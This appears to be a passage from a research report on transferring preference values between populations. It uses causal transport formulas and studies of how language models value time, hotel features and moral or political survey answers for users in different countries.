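P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

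where the sum runs over all values of z. The first term on the right comes from the study population's survey, and the second from the target population's census.

To state when this is valid, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They add a marker S wherever the two populations might differ in how something comes about. The transfer is valid if

Y is independent of S, given Z and X

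in the diagram that remains after removing every arrow into X. In other words, once the analyst knows a person's characteristics and the offer, learning which population the person belongs to reveals nothing more about the response. An arrow from S to age does no harm, because the formula corrects for it. If an arrow runs directly from S to the response, no adjustment for characteristics can make the transfer valid. The health surveys appear to be a case of this, since people with the same measured characteristics gave different answers in Portugal and England.

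The formula also works only if the study population includes people with the characteristics found in the target population. Nobody in a Norwegian survey has an income typical of Burundi, so applying an equation fitted there to Burundi means extrapolating far beyond the data.

A characteristic that stands in for something else can also violate the condition. Pearl and Bareinboim use the example of language skill standing in for age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that young people would pay $20 for something and old people $40, and that language skill has no effect on what they would pay. Half the study population is old, so the average is $30. The survey recorded language skill but not age. In this population, 80% of the old and 20% of the young speak the language well, so good speakers would pay $36 on average and the others $24.

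Suppose that 68% of the target population speak the language well, compared with 50% of the study population. Adjusting for this predicts an average of about $32. If the target population is as young as the study population but learns the language earlier, the true average is still $30, and the analyst should not have adjusted the figure. If 80% of the target population are old, the true average is $36, and the adjustment accounts for only a third of the difference. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know why the populations differ, which a larger survey of the same variables would not show.

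### Which characteristics to include

The equation that best fits the study population may not be the best one to transfer. Bateman and colleagues argue that analysts should leave out variables whose effects may be specific to the places surveyed. For example, townspeople might pay more for clean rivers in one country because they have few other places to walk, and in another because they are better educated. A coefficient for living in a town, fitted to the first country, would then be wrong for the second, even though it improves the fit in the first.

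The effect of a characteristic such as age can reverse from one good to another. Willingness to pay for cleaner rivers fell with age in Bateman and colleagues' surveys, while willingness to pay to avoid illness rose with age in the health surveys. An advisor that had learned from the river surveys that older people are willing to pay less would get the direction of the age effect wrong for illness.

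The paper's results support its recommendation only weakly. The two equations did equally well for Lithuania, the country that most needed an adjustment. The equation chosen from theory did better in the four richer countries, but the simple average beat both equations in three of them. With Lithuania left out, the two equations did equally well.

Machine learning researchers have tested the related idea of predicting an outcome only from its causes. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a simulation about smoking, nutrition and lung cancer that compared a model using every available variable with one restricted by causal knowledge. The model with every variable predicted slightly better on new data of the same kind, but the restricted model did better when the researchers applied both to a simulated clinical trial, where the variables were related differently.

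Evidence from real data is less favourable to using only causal variables. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves that a model using only causal variables has the best worst-case performance in new populations. But when the paper trained models on patients aged 75 or younger and tested them on older ones, a model that also used non-causal variables did even better than the causal-only model, probably because those variables carried information that the recorded causes missed. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites earlier work in which restricting a model to causal variables made its predictions less accurate.

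Whether to use extra predictors probably depends on how similar the new population is to the one surveyed. They are useful when the populations are much alike, but risky when the populations are very different and nobody can explain why the predictors worked. Income and distance at least have a reason to matter everywhere, although the health surveys show that even income can be misleading between countries.

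### Giving an advisor the user's age, income and country

If a developer gives the AI advisor each user's age, income and country, the age and income correct only the first kind of difference. An advisor trained on UK data still applies what it has learned about older or poorer people in the UK to older or poorer people elsewhere. So does a learned preference function that takes these details as inputs.

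Adjusting for income alone can be worse than not adjusting at all. Suppose a user in Portugal asks whether to spend £30 on a treatment that prevents one day of itchy eyes. An advisor trained on British answers would start from the British figure of £14 and lower it because the user earns less than the average Briton. It would advise against the treatment, even though the average Portuguese respondent would have paid more than twice its price.

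Including the country could in principle correct for the second kind of difference, because the model can then learn that Portuguese people value something more than people of the same age and income elsewhere. But this requires preference data from Portugal. Bateman and colleagues had to survey Lithuanians to estimate the Lithuanian term in their equation. An equation fitted only to the other four countries would have no such term, and specifying that a person is Lithuanian would not add one.

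A language model isn't quite in this position, because its training text includes a great deal about Lithuania. It may change its answer for a Lithuanian user even if nobody from Lithuania took part in its preference training. That could improve the advice if the text reflects how people there make trade-offs. The model could also be repeating a stereotype, or counting the same difference twice if it lowers a value because the user gave a low income and then lowers it again because it associates Lithuania with low incomes.

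Developers should be especially careful when an advisor infers users' characteristics from indirect clues. An advisor might infer from a user's fluent English that the user is well off. This could be a good guess where only people with expensive schooling speak English well, but in the UK fluent English is almost no evidence of wealth. Asking the user about income directly avoids this problem, which also arises in Pearl and Bareinboim's language example.

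Even a model with the right national term would leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained. In Bateman and colleagues' surveys, the standard deviation of the persistent differences between respondents was about 73, whether the equation included income, age and urban residence or none of them. About 91% of the unexplained variation was between people, and 9% was between the two answers each person gave. Both answers came from one interview about the same kind of good, so they were bound to be similar. Still, an advisor would probably learn more from a single question about a comparable purchase than from the user's age and income together.

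A developer with preference data from several countries can run Bateman and colleagues' test, with and without the adjustment, before offering the advisor in a new country. The developer should report the results for each country, because an average can hide countries where adjusting does harm. If the unadjusted figure is as accurate among countries like the new one, there is little reason to adjust. If the new country is much poorer than any in the data, the test can't show how large the error will be there.

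## How current models value money, time and risk for users in different countries

A language model may value a user's time or money differently when the prompt mentions the user's country, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model. One model values an hour of a European's time at nearly six times an hour of an African's, while another values them almost equally. In comparisons with people, models have predicted the direction in which age or gender affects choices fairly well, but have predicted differences between countries poorly.

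### The price of an hour

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* asks five models whether a user should wait an hour for a refund. The user has just arrived at an appointment, has nothing else planned that day, and would wait in a room with snacks and a bathroom. The prompt gives the user's country and the size of the refund, and the model answers only yes or no. The researchers tested all 193 UN member countries with 49 refunds between $1 and $25, then estimated the refund at which each model switches from declining to accepting in each country. The table shows averages over three wordings of the prompt.

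| Model | Africa | South America | Asia | Europe | Fit with mean income (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $1.6 | $2.7 | $6.3 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.3 | $3.0 | $3.7 | $6.6 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $6.5 | $5.5 | $8.8 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $16.8 | $16.1 | $20.7 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $15.4 | $16.2 | $18.5 | 0.24 |

All five models value a user's hour most highly in Europe, and all but Mistral Large 3 value it least in Africa. But the value depends more on the model than on the continent. Mistral Large 3 values an African user's hour at 15 times GLM-5.2's figure, while no model's European average is more than six times its African average. If a clinic offered $10 to a user in an average African country, three of the models would accept and two would decline.

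An advisor that overvalues the user's time can turn down money the user would gladly have taken, while one that undervalues it can have the user spend an hour in a waiting room for a dollar or two.

The last column shows the share of the variation between countries, from 0 to 1, that a linear function of average household income explains. A high figure doesn't mean that the model responds to income by the right amount. For example, a model that valued an hour at $20 plus one cent for each dollar of daily income would score 1, even though its values would barely differ between countries.

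### Implied income elasticities

The size of the response is easier to judge as an income elasticity. The income-adjustment formula can be turned around to give one:

Elasticity = log(European value / African value) / log(European income / African income)

Income per person in the average European country is very roughly eight times that in the average African country after adjusting for price levels, and sixteen times at market exchange rates. These gaps and the continent averages imply the following rough elasticities.

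| Model | European value / African value | Elasticity, eightfold income gap | Elasticity, sixteenfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The sixteenfold gap is probably the better one to use, because the refunds were in US dollars and a user would have to exchange them at market rates.

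People's values of time seem to rise faster with income than the values most of these models use. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* cites a common rule of thumb in transport research that an hour is worth about 25% of a person's after-tax hourly wage. It also cites Whittington and Cook, who put the share at about 50% in low- and middle-income countries. If both shares are right, someone in a poorer country who earns a sixteenth as much as someone in a richer one values an hour at an eighth as much, an income elasticity of 0.75. If the income gap is eightfold, the elasticity is about 0.67.

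GLM-5.2 is close to the shares found in travel research, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is somewhat below them, and the other three models respond much less to income. The comparison is loose because the experiment was about what payment would make up for sitting in a waiting room, not about travel. People often ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The models also respond to something other than income. The researchers fitted a line relating each model's values to GDP per person. For both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no South American country was above the line, while most countries in Oceania were. So a user in Peru would tend to get a lower value than a user in an equally rich Pacific country. People in the two regions may really differ in how they value time, or the models may have picked up an impression of South America from their training text. Part of the gap could still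 be due to income, since both models' values followed household income more closely than GDP per person.

### How the experiment's design affects the results

The researchers recorded any value below $1 as $1 and any value above $25 as $25, which limits what the experiment can show about poor countries. At Burundi's income of $260 per person, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns about 13 cents an hour, and half of that is less than 7 cents. A model that valued a Burundian user's hour at 7 cents would get the same recorded value as one that valued it at a dollar. GLM-5.2's African average is barely above the $1 minimum, so its true elasticity may be higher than the one in the table.

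The $25 ceiling distorts the figures for the two most generous models. Under one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3 reached it for every country and Claude Haiku 4.5 for most of them. If Claude's averages under that wording were close to $25 on both continents, its averages under the other two would be about $7 for Africa and $18.50 for Europe. Its elasticity would then be 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 0.2. The same correction leaves Mistral's at about 0.1.

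The three wordings describe the same situation, so a user's location can matter less than how a developer phrases the instructions. A pilot tested six versions of the refund list that differed only in the number and spacing of the refunds, and Mistral's value for an hour in Afghanistan ranged from $12.30 to more than $25. In two versions, Mistral valued an hour in Afghanistan more highly than an hour in Switzerland. Claude Haiku 4.5's value for Afghanistan was at least $23.50 in all six. An advisor that acted on Haiku's value would turn down $20 for an hour's wait, even though $20 is several days' pay for most workers there.

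Two of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, are small versions of larger ones, and developers' strongest models may behave differently. The pilot also included Gemini 3.5, which valued an hour at less than $1 in Afghanistan and about $24 in Switzerland, a wider range than any other model in the pilot. The researchers later dropped Gemini 3.5 because of its cost.

Nobody has put the same question to people in 193 countries, so the experiment can't show which model is right. It also told the models nothing about the user except their country, so a doctor in Nairobi and a Kenyan farm worker would get the same price, although the doctor may earn many times more. The refunds were all in US dollars, and an offer in Kenyan shillings might have produced a different answer.

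### What a better hotel room is worth

The hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues gives some idea of whether a model has the user's priorities in the right order, because it covers six features of a room. A price for time alone can't show this. The table compares three models' valuations with those of the human guests in Hong Kong, in HK$ a night.

| Feature | Human guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
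|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 165 | 304 | 325 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 128 | 377 | 1,287 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

The models valued the view and the floor less than the guests did. For the other four features, ten of the twelve model values are higher than the guests' values.

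The guests would pay about six times as much for the harbour view as for free cancellation. Gemini 3.1 Pro valued the view at 60% of free cancellation, and the other two models valued it at less than a third. Adjusting for income with a single elasticity can't correct this mismatch, because it multiplies both values by the same number. If a developer halved all of Gemini's values for a poorer country, the advisor would still give up the view to keep free cancellation.

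The guests all came from one study at one medium-sized hotel, and people elsewhere may well care less about a harbour view. Reusens and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a reference point, not as the correct answer.

### Models overreact to descriptions of the user

Reusens and colleagues also told the models that the user was either a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible or a business traveller whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. In the human study, business travellers would pay HK$513 for club access, 25% more than the HK$411 leisure travellers would pay. GPT-4o valued it at HK$12,730 for the business traveller, about 79 times its value of HK$160 for the student. Gemini 3.1 Pro valued it at more than HK$92,000 a night for the business traveller and always picked the cheapest room for the student.

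The prompts partly explain these results. A traveller whose company pays for everything has little reason to care about the price, and few of the real leisure guests are likely to have been students on a tight budget. But a real company would object to paying HK$92,000 for breakfast and cocktails, and even a student might pay slightly more for a room they can cancel.

Past choices had a similar effect. Earlier bookings of the more expensive room raised the value of club access about sixfold for Llama 3.3 70B, more than eightfold for GPT-4o and tenfold for Gemini. Three bookings of the cheaper room lowered it for all three models. This could help with transfer, because users in poorer countries will usually have cheaper bookings in their history, so the advisor will adjust in the right direction. But three bookings only put a few bounds on what someone would pay, and a six- to tenfold increase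 is far larger than those bounds can justify.

A hotel's description of its rooms can change the models' values as much as a sizeable difference in income would. When Reusens and colleagues removed the breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, its value fell by about half in every model. When they added two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, the value of the harbour view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some of this is reasonable, since a guest would also pay less for a club that might not serve breakfast. But with an elasticity of 1, an analyst would also halve the value for a user with half the income. Changing the currency from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars mattered less, though it made GPT-4o's value for club access more extreme.

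### The Global Preference Survey

To find out whether models capture differences between countries, researchers need answers to the same questions from many countries. The largest source is the Global Preference Survey, in which the economist Armin Falk and colleagues questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries that account for roughly 90% of the world's population and income. The survey covers willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, and two kinds of reciprocity: returning favours and punishing unfair treatment.

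To measure patience, interviewers asked people to assume there would be no inflation and choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum in twelve months. The next question offered more for waiting if the person had chosen the money today, and less if they had chosen to wait. Five choices place a person in one of 32 ranges. The questions about risk worked the same way, with a choice between a certain payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. People also rated their own patience and willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

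*The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, an early paper on the survey, found that preferences differed substantially between countries and even more between individuals. They varied with age, gender and cognitive ability, and helped predict whether people saved money and how much schooling they had. People in richer countries were more patient on average, with a correlation of 0.63 between a country's average patience and the logarithm of its GDP per person.

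An advisor learns little about a user's patience from the user's country, since most of the variation is between individuals in the same country. If a tenth of the variance in patience were between countries, an advisor that knew every national average exactly would reduce the typical error of its guess by only about 5%, because the remaining error is proportional to the square root of 0.9.

### Replaying the survey with simulated people

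*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* tested whether models could stand in for the people in this survey. For each of about 70,000 respondents in 74 countries, the researchers gave a model the person's age, gender, self-rated cognitive skills, region and country, usually in the local language. The model then answered the survey's questions as that person, one at a time and without access to its earlier answers. The researchers collected answers from eight model versions, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, between August 2024 and October 2025. Newer models may do better.

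The simulated people modestly resembled the real ones. Within almost every country, people who took more risks in the survey also tended to take more in the simulation, and the same was true of patience. For trust, the correlation was positive in only about half of the countries, about what chance would produce.

Most of this success came from predicting how preferences vary with age, gender and cognitive skills. On average, when one simulated person scored a point higher than another on some preference, the corresponding real person scored only 0.09 points higher. Controlling for age, gender and cognitive skills reduced this to 0.02. The models could predict that women take fewer risks than men on average, but they could hardly predict how two women of the same age and cognitive skills would differ.

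They also exaggerated some of these patterns, as the hotel models did with the student and the business traveller. In the survey, people who rated their maths skills more highly were slightly more patient, and in the simulation this effect was six to ten times as large.

The results for whole countries were much worse. The researchers took 35 published correlations between countries' preferences and other national characteristics, such as wealth or strong family ties, and checked whether each model's simulated data showed a significant correlation in the same direction. GPT-4o reproduced 13, and GPT-4o mini reproduced one. Only two of the eight versions reproduced the finding that richer countries are more patient, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite.

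Sampling noise can't explain these failures. When the researchers split each country's simulated respondents into two random halves, the halves gave almost identical national averages, with a correlation of about 0.99. A developer who checked only whether a model's answers were consistent would have missed the failures.

At the national level, GPT-4o mini did better in English than in local languages, reproducing seven of the 35 correlations. However, a programming error affected some of its local-language answers, so the comparison doesn't clearly show whether translating prompts into a user's language makes a model represent the country less accurately.

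Models matched human answers more closely in richer countries with better digital infrastructure. A country's population and number of internet users made little difference. Models are therefore a weaker substitute for missing surveys in poorer countries, where surveys are scarcest.

The simulation partly captured the effect of each country's different mix of people, but mostly missed differences between similar people in different countries. Function transfer has the same weakness, so replacing a survey equation with a language model of this generation would not have fixed it.

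### GPT-5.4 and American lives

GPT-5.4, a more recent model, has done well in a comparison with people from a single country. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave 2,907 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, hobbies and the cause of death. The researchers randomly varied features such as household income, age at death and whether the person had a hard time at work. They then gave the model the same pairs.

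GPT-5.4 predicted an American's choice better than another American's choice did. Two Americans who saw the same pair of options agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a random American was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned before answering.

This is partly because people are inconsistent. When the researchers showed them the same pair again about four weeks later, the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.49. GPT-5.4's answers to a repeated pair had a correlation of 0.83. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated this noise from the model's knowledge of what people want with the formula

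Correlation between model and person = λ × √(person's consistency) × √(model's consistency) × (1 − 2m)

Here m is the average share of people who truly prefer the less popular life in a pair, estimated at 0.20. The term λ is the probability that the model identifies the majority's preference; otherwise, it chooses at random. If λ were 1, the formula would give √0.49 × √0.83 × 0.6, or about 0.38. The observed 0.33 implies that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference about 86% of the time. With reasoning, the figure was 92%.

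Predicting which life people prefer is easier than predicting how much income they would give up for an improvement. Answering directly, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life 44% more than the Americans did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. These errors are close to the median transfer error of 39% that Kaul and colleagues found, which is impressive for a model that had no survey to transfer from. The human results were unpublished at the time, so GPT-5.4 can't have memorised them.

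Reasoning made the valuations worse, even though it improved the predictions of which life people would choose. The error for longevity rose to 126%, and the error for hardship became a 75% overestimate. A developer who tested only how often an advisor picked the same option as its users could miss this.

Abdel Haq and colleagues report that the direct answers were statistically compatible with the human values. Kristofersson and Navrud criticised this kind of test. The 90% confidence interval for the longevity error runs from about 5% to 83%, so we can't conclude from these data that the model is accurate to within 20%.

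### Why a match with Americans doesn't show transfer

The instructions to GPT-5.4 began by telling it that it was an adult American. The study tested one population, probably one that the model's training text covers unusually well. A model that applied American preferences to everyone would have done equally well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans would give up 10% of their income to live two years longer and Kenyans would give up 5%. A model that answers 10% for both is right for Americans but gives twice the correct figure for Kenyans. To find out whether the model's answers differ between the countries as people's do, researchers would have to put the same choices to people in both countries and to the model, changing the country in its instructions. Any stories used to present the choices would need adapting too, because Kenyan readers might find little to recognise in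 one about a folk musician from Tennessee.

Abdel Haq and colleagues leave the question of particular groups to future research, but one of their additional tests gives some reason for caution. They told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the person's answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, patience and the importance of a long life. The model's choices changed noticeably, but its predictions did not improve overall. With all this information, the correlation between its choices and people's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when it answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. If people's own statements about risk and patience helped GPT-5.4 so little, developers should not assume that telling it a user's country will help more.

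## Moral and political values, which have no income elasticity

Users also ask AI advisors questions that can't be settled by comparing prices, such as whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, report a cousin who cheats on taxes, or marry outside the family's religion. The advice will reflect some view of family, authority or fairness, and these views differ between countries. Economists' tools for transferring prices don't work here, so researchers compare models' answers to survey questions with people's answers. In most of these comparisons, models' answers are closest to those of people in rich Western countries, and naming another country in the prompt moves them only part of the way toward that country's answers. A small change in how researchers present a question can also affect the measurements more than the real differences between countries do.

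### Why percentages and income adjustments fail

Respondents to the World Values Survey, conducted around the world since 1981, rate whether actions such as divorce are justifiable on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If a country's average rating is 3 and a model's rating is 6, the transfer error formula gives 100%. Numbering the scale from 0 to 9 would change the ratings to 2 and 5, and the error to 150%. Reversing the original scale, so that 1 means always and 10 means never, would change the ratings to 8 and 5, and the error to 38%.

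Percentages work for money because zero dollars means a person gives up nothing, but "never justifiable" is just one end of a scale, and its number is arbitrary.

The income formula has the same problem, since it multiplies a value by some fraction. There is no reason to think someone with half the income finds divorce half as justifiable. Income, like age and religion, can still help predict opinions, but researchers have to estimate its effect for each question, and the effect may go in either direction.

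### Distances between sets of answers

One replacement is the gap between two averages as a share of the scale, but this can miss a lot. In the invented example below, people in a divided country and a model both rate how important religion is in life.

| Answer | Share of people | Share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very important | 40% | 10% |
| 2. Rather important | 10% | 40% |
| 3. Not very important | 10% | 40% |
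| 4. Not at all important | 40% | 10% |

Both averages are 2.5, so the gap between them is zero. But most of these people feel strongly about religion one way or the other, and the model's answers are mostly lukewarm.

The Wasserstein distance picks this up. It measures how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one column into the other. Here 30% of people would move from answer 1 to answer 2, and another 30% from answer 4 to answer 3. That is 0.6 steps per person. Dividing by 3, the most steps anyone could move, gives a distance of 0.2. In general, for a scale with K answers,

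Distance = [ |F(1) − G(1)| + … + |F(K − 1) − G(K − 1)| ] / (K − 1)

where F(k) is the share of people who gave answer k or a lower one, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The distance is 0 if the columns match and 1 if everyone is at one end and the model is always at the other.

Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up p × log(p / q) over the answers, where p and q are the two shares for each answer. It ignores the order of the answers, so it penalizes mistaking "very important" for "rather important" as much as mistaking it for "not at all important". *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.47 between this measure and the squared gap between averages, so a model can score well on one and poorly on the other.

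To compare whole countries, researchers combine answers to many survey questions into a single measure of cultural distance. Some take the square root of the average squared gap between the countries' answers. Others use the fixation index, borrowed from genetics, which is the share of variation that lies between populations rather than within them. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map reduces survey answers to two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

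Libovický rescaled the survey's answers to run from 0 to 1 and found an average squared gap of 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. On a ten-point scale, these correspond to typical gaps of about 0.9 and 2.4 points. They measure the error from using one country's answers for another, which makes them the closest equivalent of the error in a unit value transfer. If a model's average squared error on American answers is more than 0.009, British survey answers are a better guide to American opinion than the model is.

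### Asking in the local language

A developer might hope that a model will answer as people in Turkey do when users write in Turkish. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it how justifiable 13 actions are, including bribe-taking, abortion and the death penalty. For each country, they used the languages in which the World Values Survey and the European Values Study had conducted interviews there. They asked each question ten times per language, then averaged the answers for each country, weighting each language by its share of the interviews.

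The model's answers did vary with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues also calculated the distance between every pair of countries, once from people's answers and once from the model's:

Distance between two countries = √(average over questions of the squared gap)

If two countries differ by 3 points on one question and 1 point on another, for instance, the distance between them is √5, or about 2.2. Western countries were generally closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances within each of the two groups grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

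The pattern depended on the topic:

- For tax cheating, fare dodging, false benefit claims and bribes, the model answered close to "never justifiable" in nearly every language, and was stricter than people in most countries.
- For homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around those of Western populations, so the errors were larger elsewhere.
- For political violence, people in nearly all countries were strongly opposed, while the model's answers were often near the middle of the scale and varied more between countries.

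On the second group of topics, Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about which way the model erred outside the West. In their results, they describe it as more restrictive than local people, but in their discussion they imply that it was more permissive, because it moved towards the more accepting Western answers. The second reading fits the clustering better.

An advisor isn't always at fault when its answers differ from public opinion. Even if many people in a country tolerate bribes, a developer may not want the advisor to recommend one. These distances measure how well a model's answers match a population's. Whether they should match is a separate moral question, much as it was for income-adjusted values of life.

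Language is also a poor stand-in for country. All the interviews in Mexico and Argentina were in Spanish, and all those in Egypt and Tunisia were in Arabic. A method that relies on language alone predicts the same opinions for Mexicans and Argentines, however much their actual opinions differ.

### Naming the country

An alternative to prompting a model in a country's language is to tell it which country to answer for. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared the two approaches in late 2024 and April 2025, using ten models, 63 survey questions and 11 countries, each paired with its main language. With four versions of each prompt and 12 repetitions, this gave 332,640 responses. Some prompts used only the local language, some asked in English for the perspective of, say, a Turkish person, and some did both.

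Naming the culture improved the match with public opinion more than changing the language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Under every approach, American, European and Chinese models all stayed too close to the values of four of the 11 countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

Some of the responses were caricatures. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, one model's answer was to lead bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Another model began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". An advisor that relies on such stereotypes could easily offend the users it is meant to suit.

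The surveys themselves have translation problems. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the German version of the question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal relationship. It is still fair to compare a model with people who saw the same wording, but part of the measured distance between Germany and Egypt arises because respondents in the two countries answered different questions.

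Newer models have similar limits. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions, in 13 combinations of language and country. Its prompts gave the user's country, told the model to play someone from that country, or asked how people there would answer. Mentioning the country often changed the answers a lot, but not always toward those of people who live there. The type of prompt also affected the answers, so a model that can forecast Turkish opinion when asked may not use that knowledge when advising a Turkish user.

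### Country and personal characteristics in Europe

If people's opinions depended mainly on age, education and religion, a developer could ask users about those and ignore their country. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested whether this holds for people's agreement with AI models. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each in English, without mentioning any country. They compared each model's most common answers with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

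The score for one person, one model and one question is

Alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

On a five-point question, a person who answers 2 has an alignment score of 0.6 with a model that answers 4. The models' average scores across questions and people ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

The average Swede's score was 0.09 higher than the average Bulgarian's, the largest gap between any two countries. The largest gap for any single personal characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People who were richer, better educated or less religious tended to agree more with the models.

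Wightman and colleagues then reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same mix of ages, education levels, religions and so on. The spread between countries shrank by only 1 to 15%, depending on the model. The European health surveys showed a similar pattern for illness.

A person's country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in alignment scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22% for the other eight models. Country explained about as much as all 15 personal characteristics together, or more. Country and characteristics combined explained 28 to 43%, so most of the variation was between people from the same country with similar measured characteristics.

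These percentages describe agreement with a particular model, so they can mislead as a measure of how much values depend on nationality. Mistral Large often chose the middle of the scale, which is equally far from strong agreement and strong disagreement. People at opposite ends therefore got the same score on those statements, however different their countries were. This may be why country explained so little for that model.

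Answers near the midpoint also raise the score. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always picks the midpoint has an average alignment of 0.76, while one that always picks an endpoint has 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average alignment of the ten models, also tended to choose the midpoint. Training an advisor to maximise this score could produce one that avoids taking any position.

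The results also depended on the kind of question. Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about abstract values, which ask respondents how much they resemble a described person. Practical opinions may depend more on a country's politics and media than abstract values do. An advisor could therefore share a user's general values and still disagree about what to do.

### Value profiles as a form of function transfer

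Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe people to a model by their values instead of their age or income. They turned each World Values Survey respondent's answers to the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short sentences. They then gave the model one person's sentences and asked it to answer other survey questions as that person would. To predict Ghana's answers, for example, they averaged the model's answers over many respondents from Ghana.

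This is function transfer with a language model in place of the equation. In the transport formula, the Ghanaian survey provides the distribution of characteristics in the target population, and the model provides the link between characteristics and answers. The characteristics are unusually informative because they are themselves opinions.

The researchers tested 12 models on 35 other questions in ten countries, nine of them chosen for their extreme positions on the map. For most combinations of model and country, the value profiles gave lower errors than naming the country or describing people by age, education and similar traits. The gains were largest in countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana, and much smaller where simple prompts already did well, as in the United Kingdom. Adding the person's nationality to a value profile helped only modestly. Most of the benefit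 came from the first few profiles, so the method doesn't need thousands of them.

The method still needs a survey in the target country, but the developer can ask fewer questions. The test was fairly easy, since the ten items cover belief in God and attitudes to homosexuality and abortion, and the questions to predict included religious attendance and divorce. Abels and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of prompting. An ordinary regression on the same ten items, or copying the answers of a similar country, might have done as well.

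The predicted answers were also too uniform, as in the religion example above. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, spreads them out but pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues added a second adjustment to restore the original average, and the spread then came much closer to that of real people. They warn that good predictions for a population don't imply good predictions for individuals, and an advisor usually serves individuals.

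### How stable the measurements are

All of these studies assume that a model's survey answers reflect something lasting about it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation* with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with a number instead of the text of its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. The choice of format could therefore determine whether a study places a model near France or near Nigeria.

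The researchers also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. When the researchers optimised the prompts on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.9. Copying another country's survey answers would therefore usually have worked better than asking the model. Part of the gap may come from the method, since a national average can fall between two options but a model has to pick one.

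Libovický found that how a researcher draws answers from a model matters as much as the wording. When a small Mistral model reasoned before answering and he sampled many of its responses, its average squared gap from American opinion was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he took just the one response built from the most likely words, the gap was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran.

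Although the model's answers came close to the average American's, it combined them in ways that Americans don't. People's views on different topics are often correlated. Those who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of answers and measured how far the model's correlations were from people's. The distance was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ran from 0.64 to 0.95. An advisor that infers a user's view on one topic from their view on another relies on these correlations.

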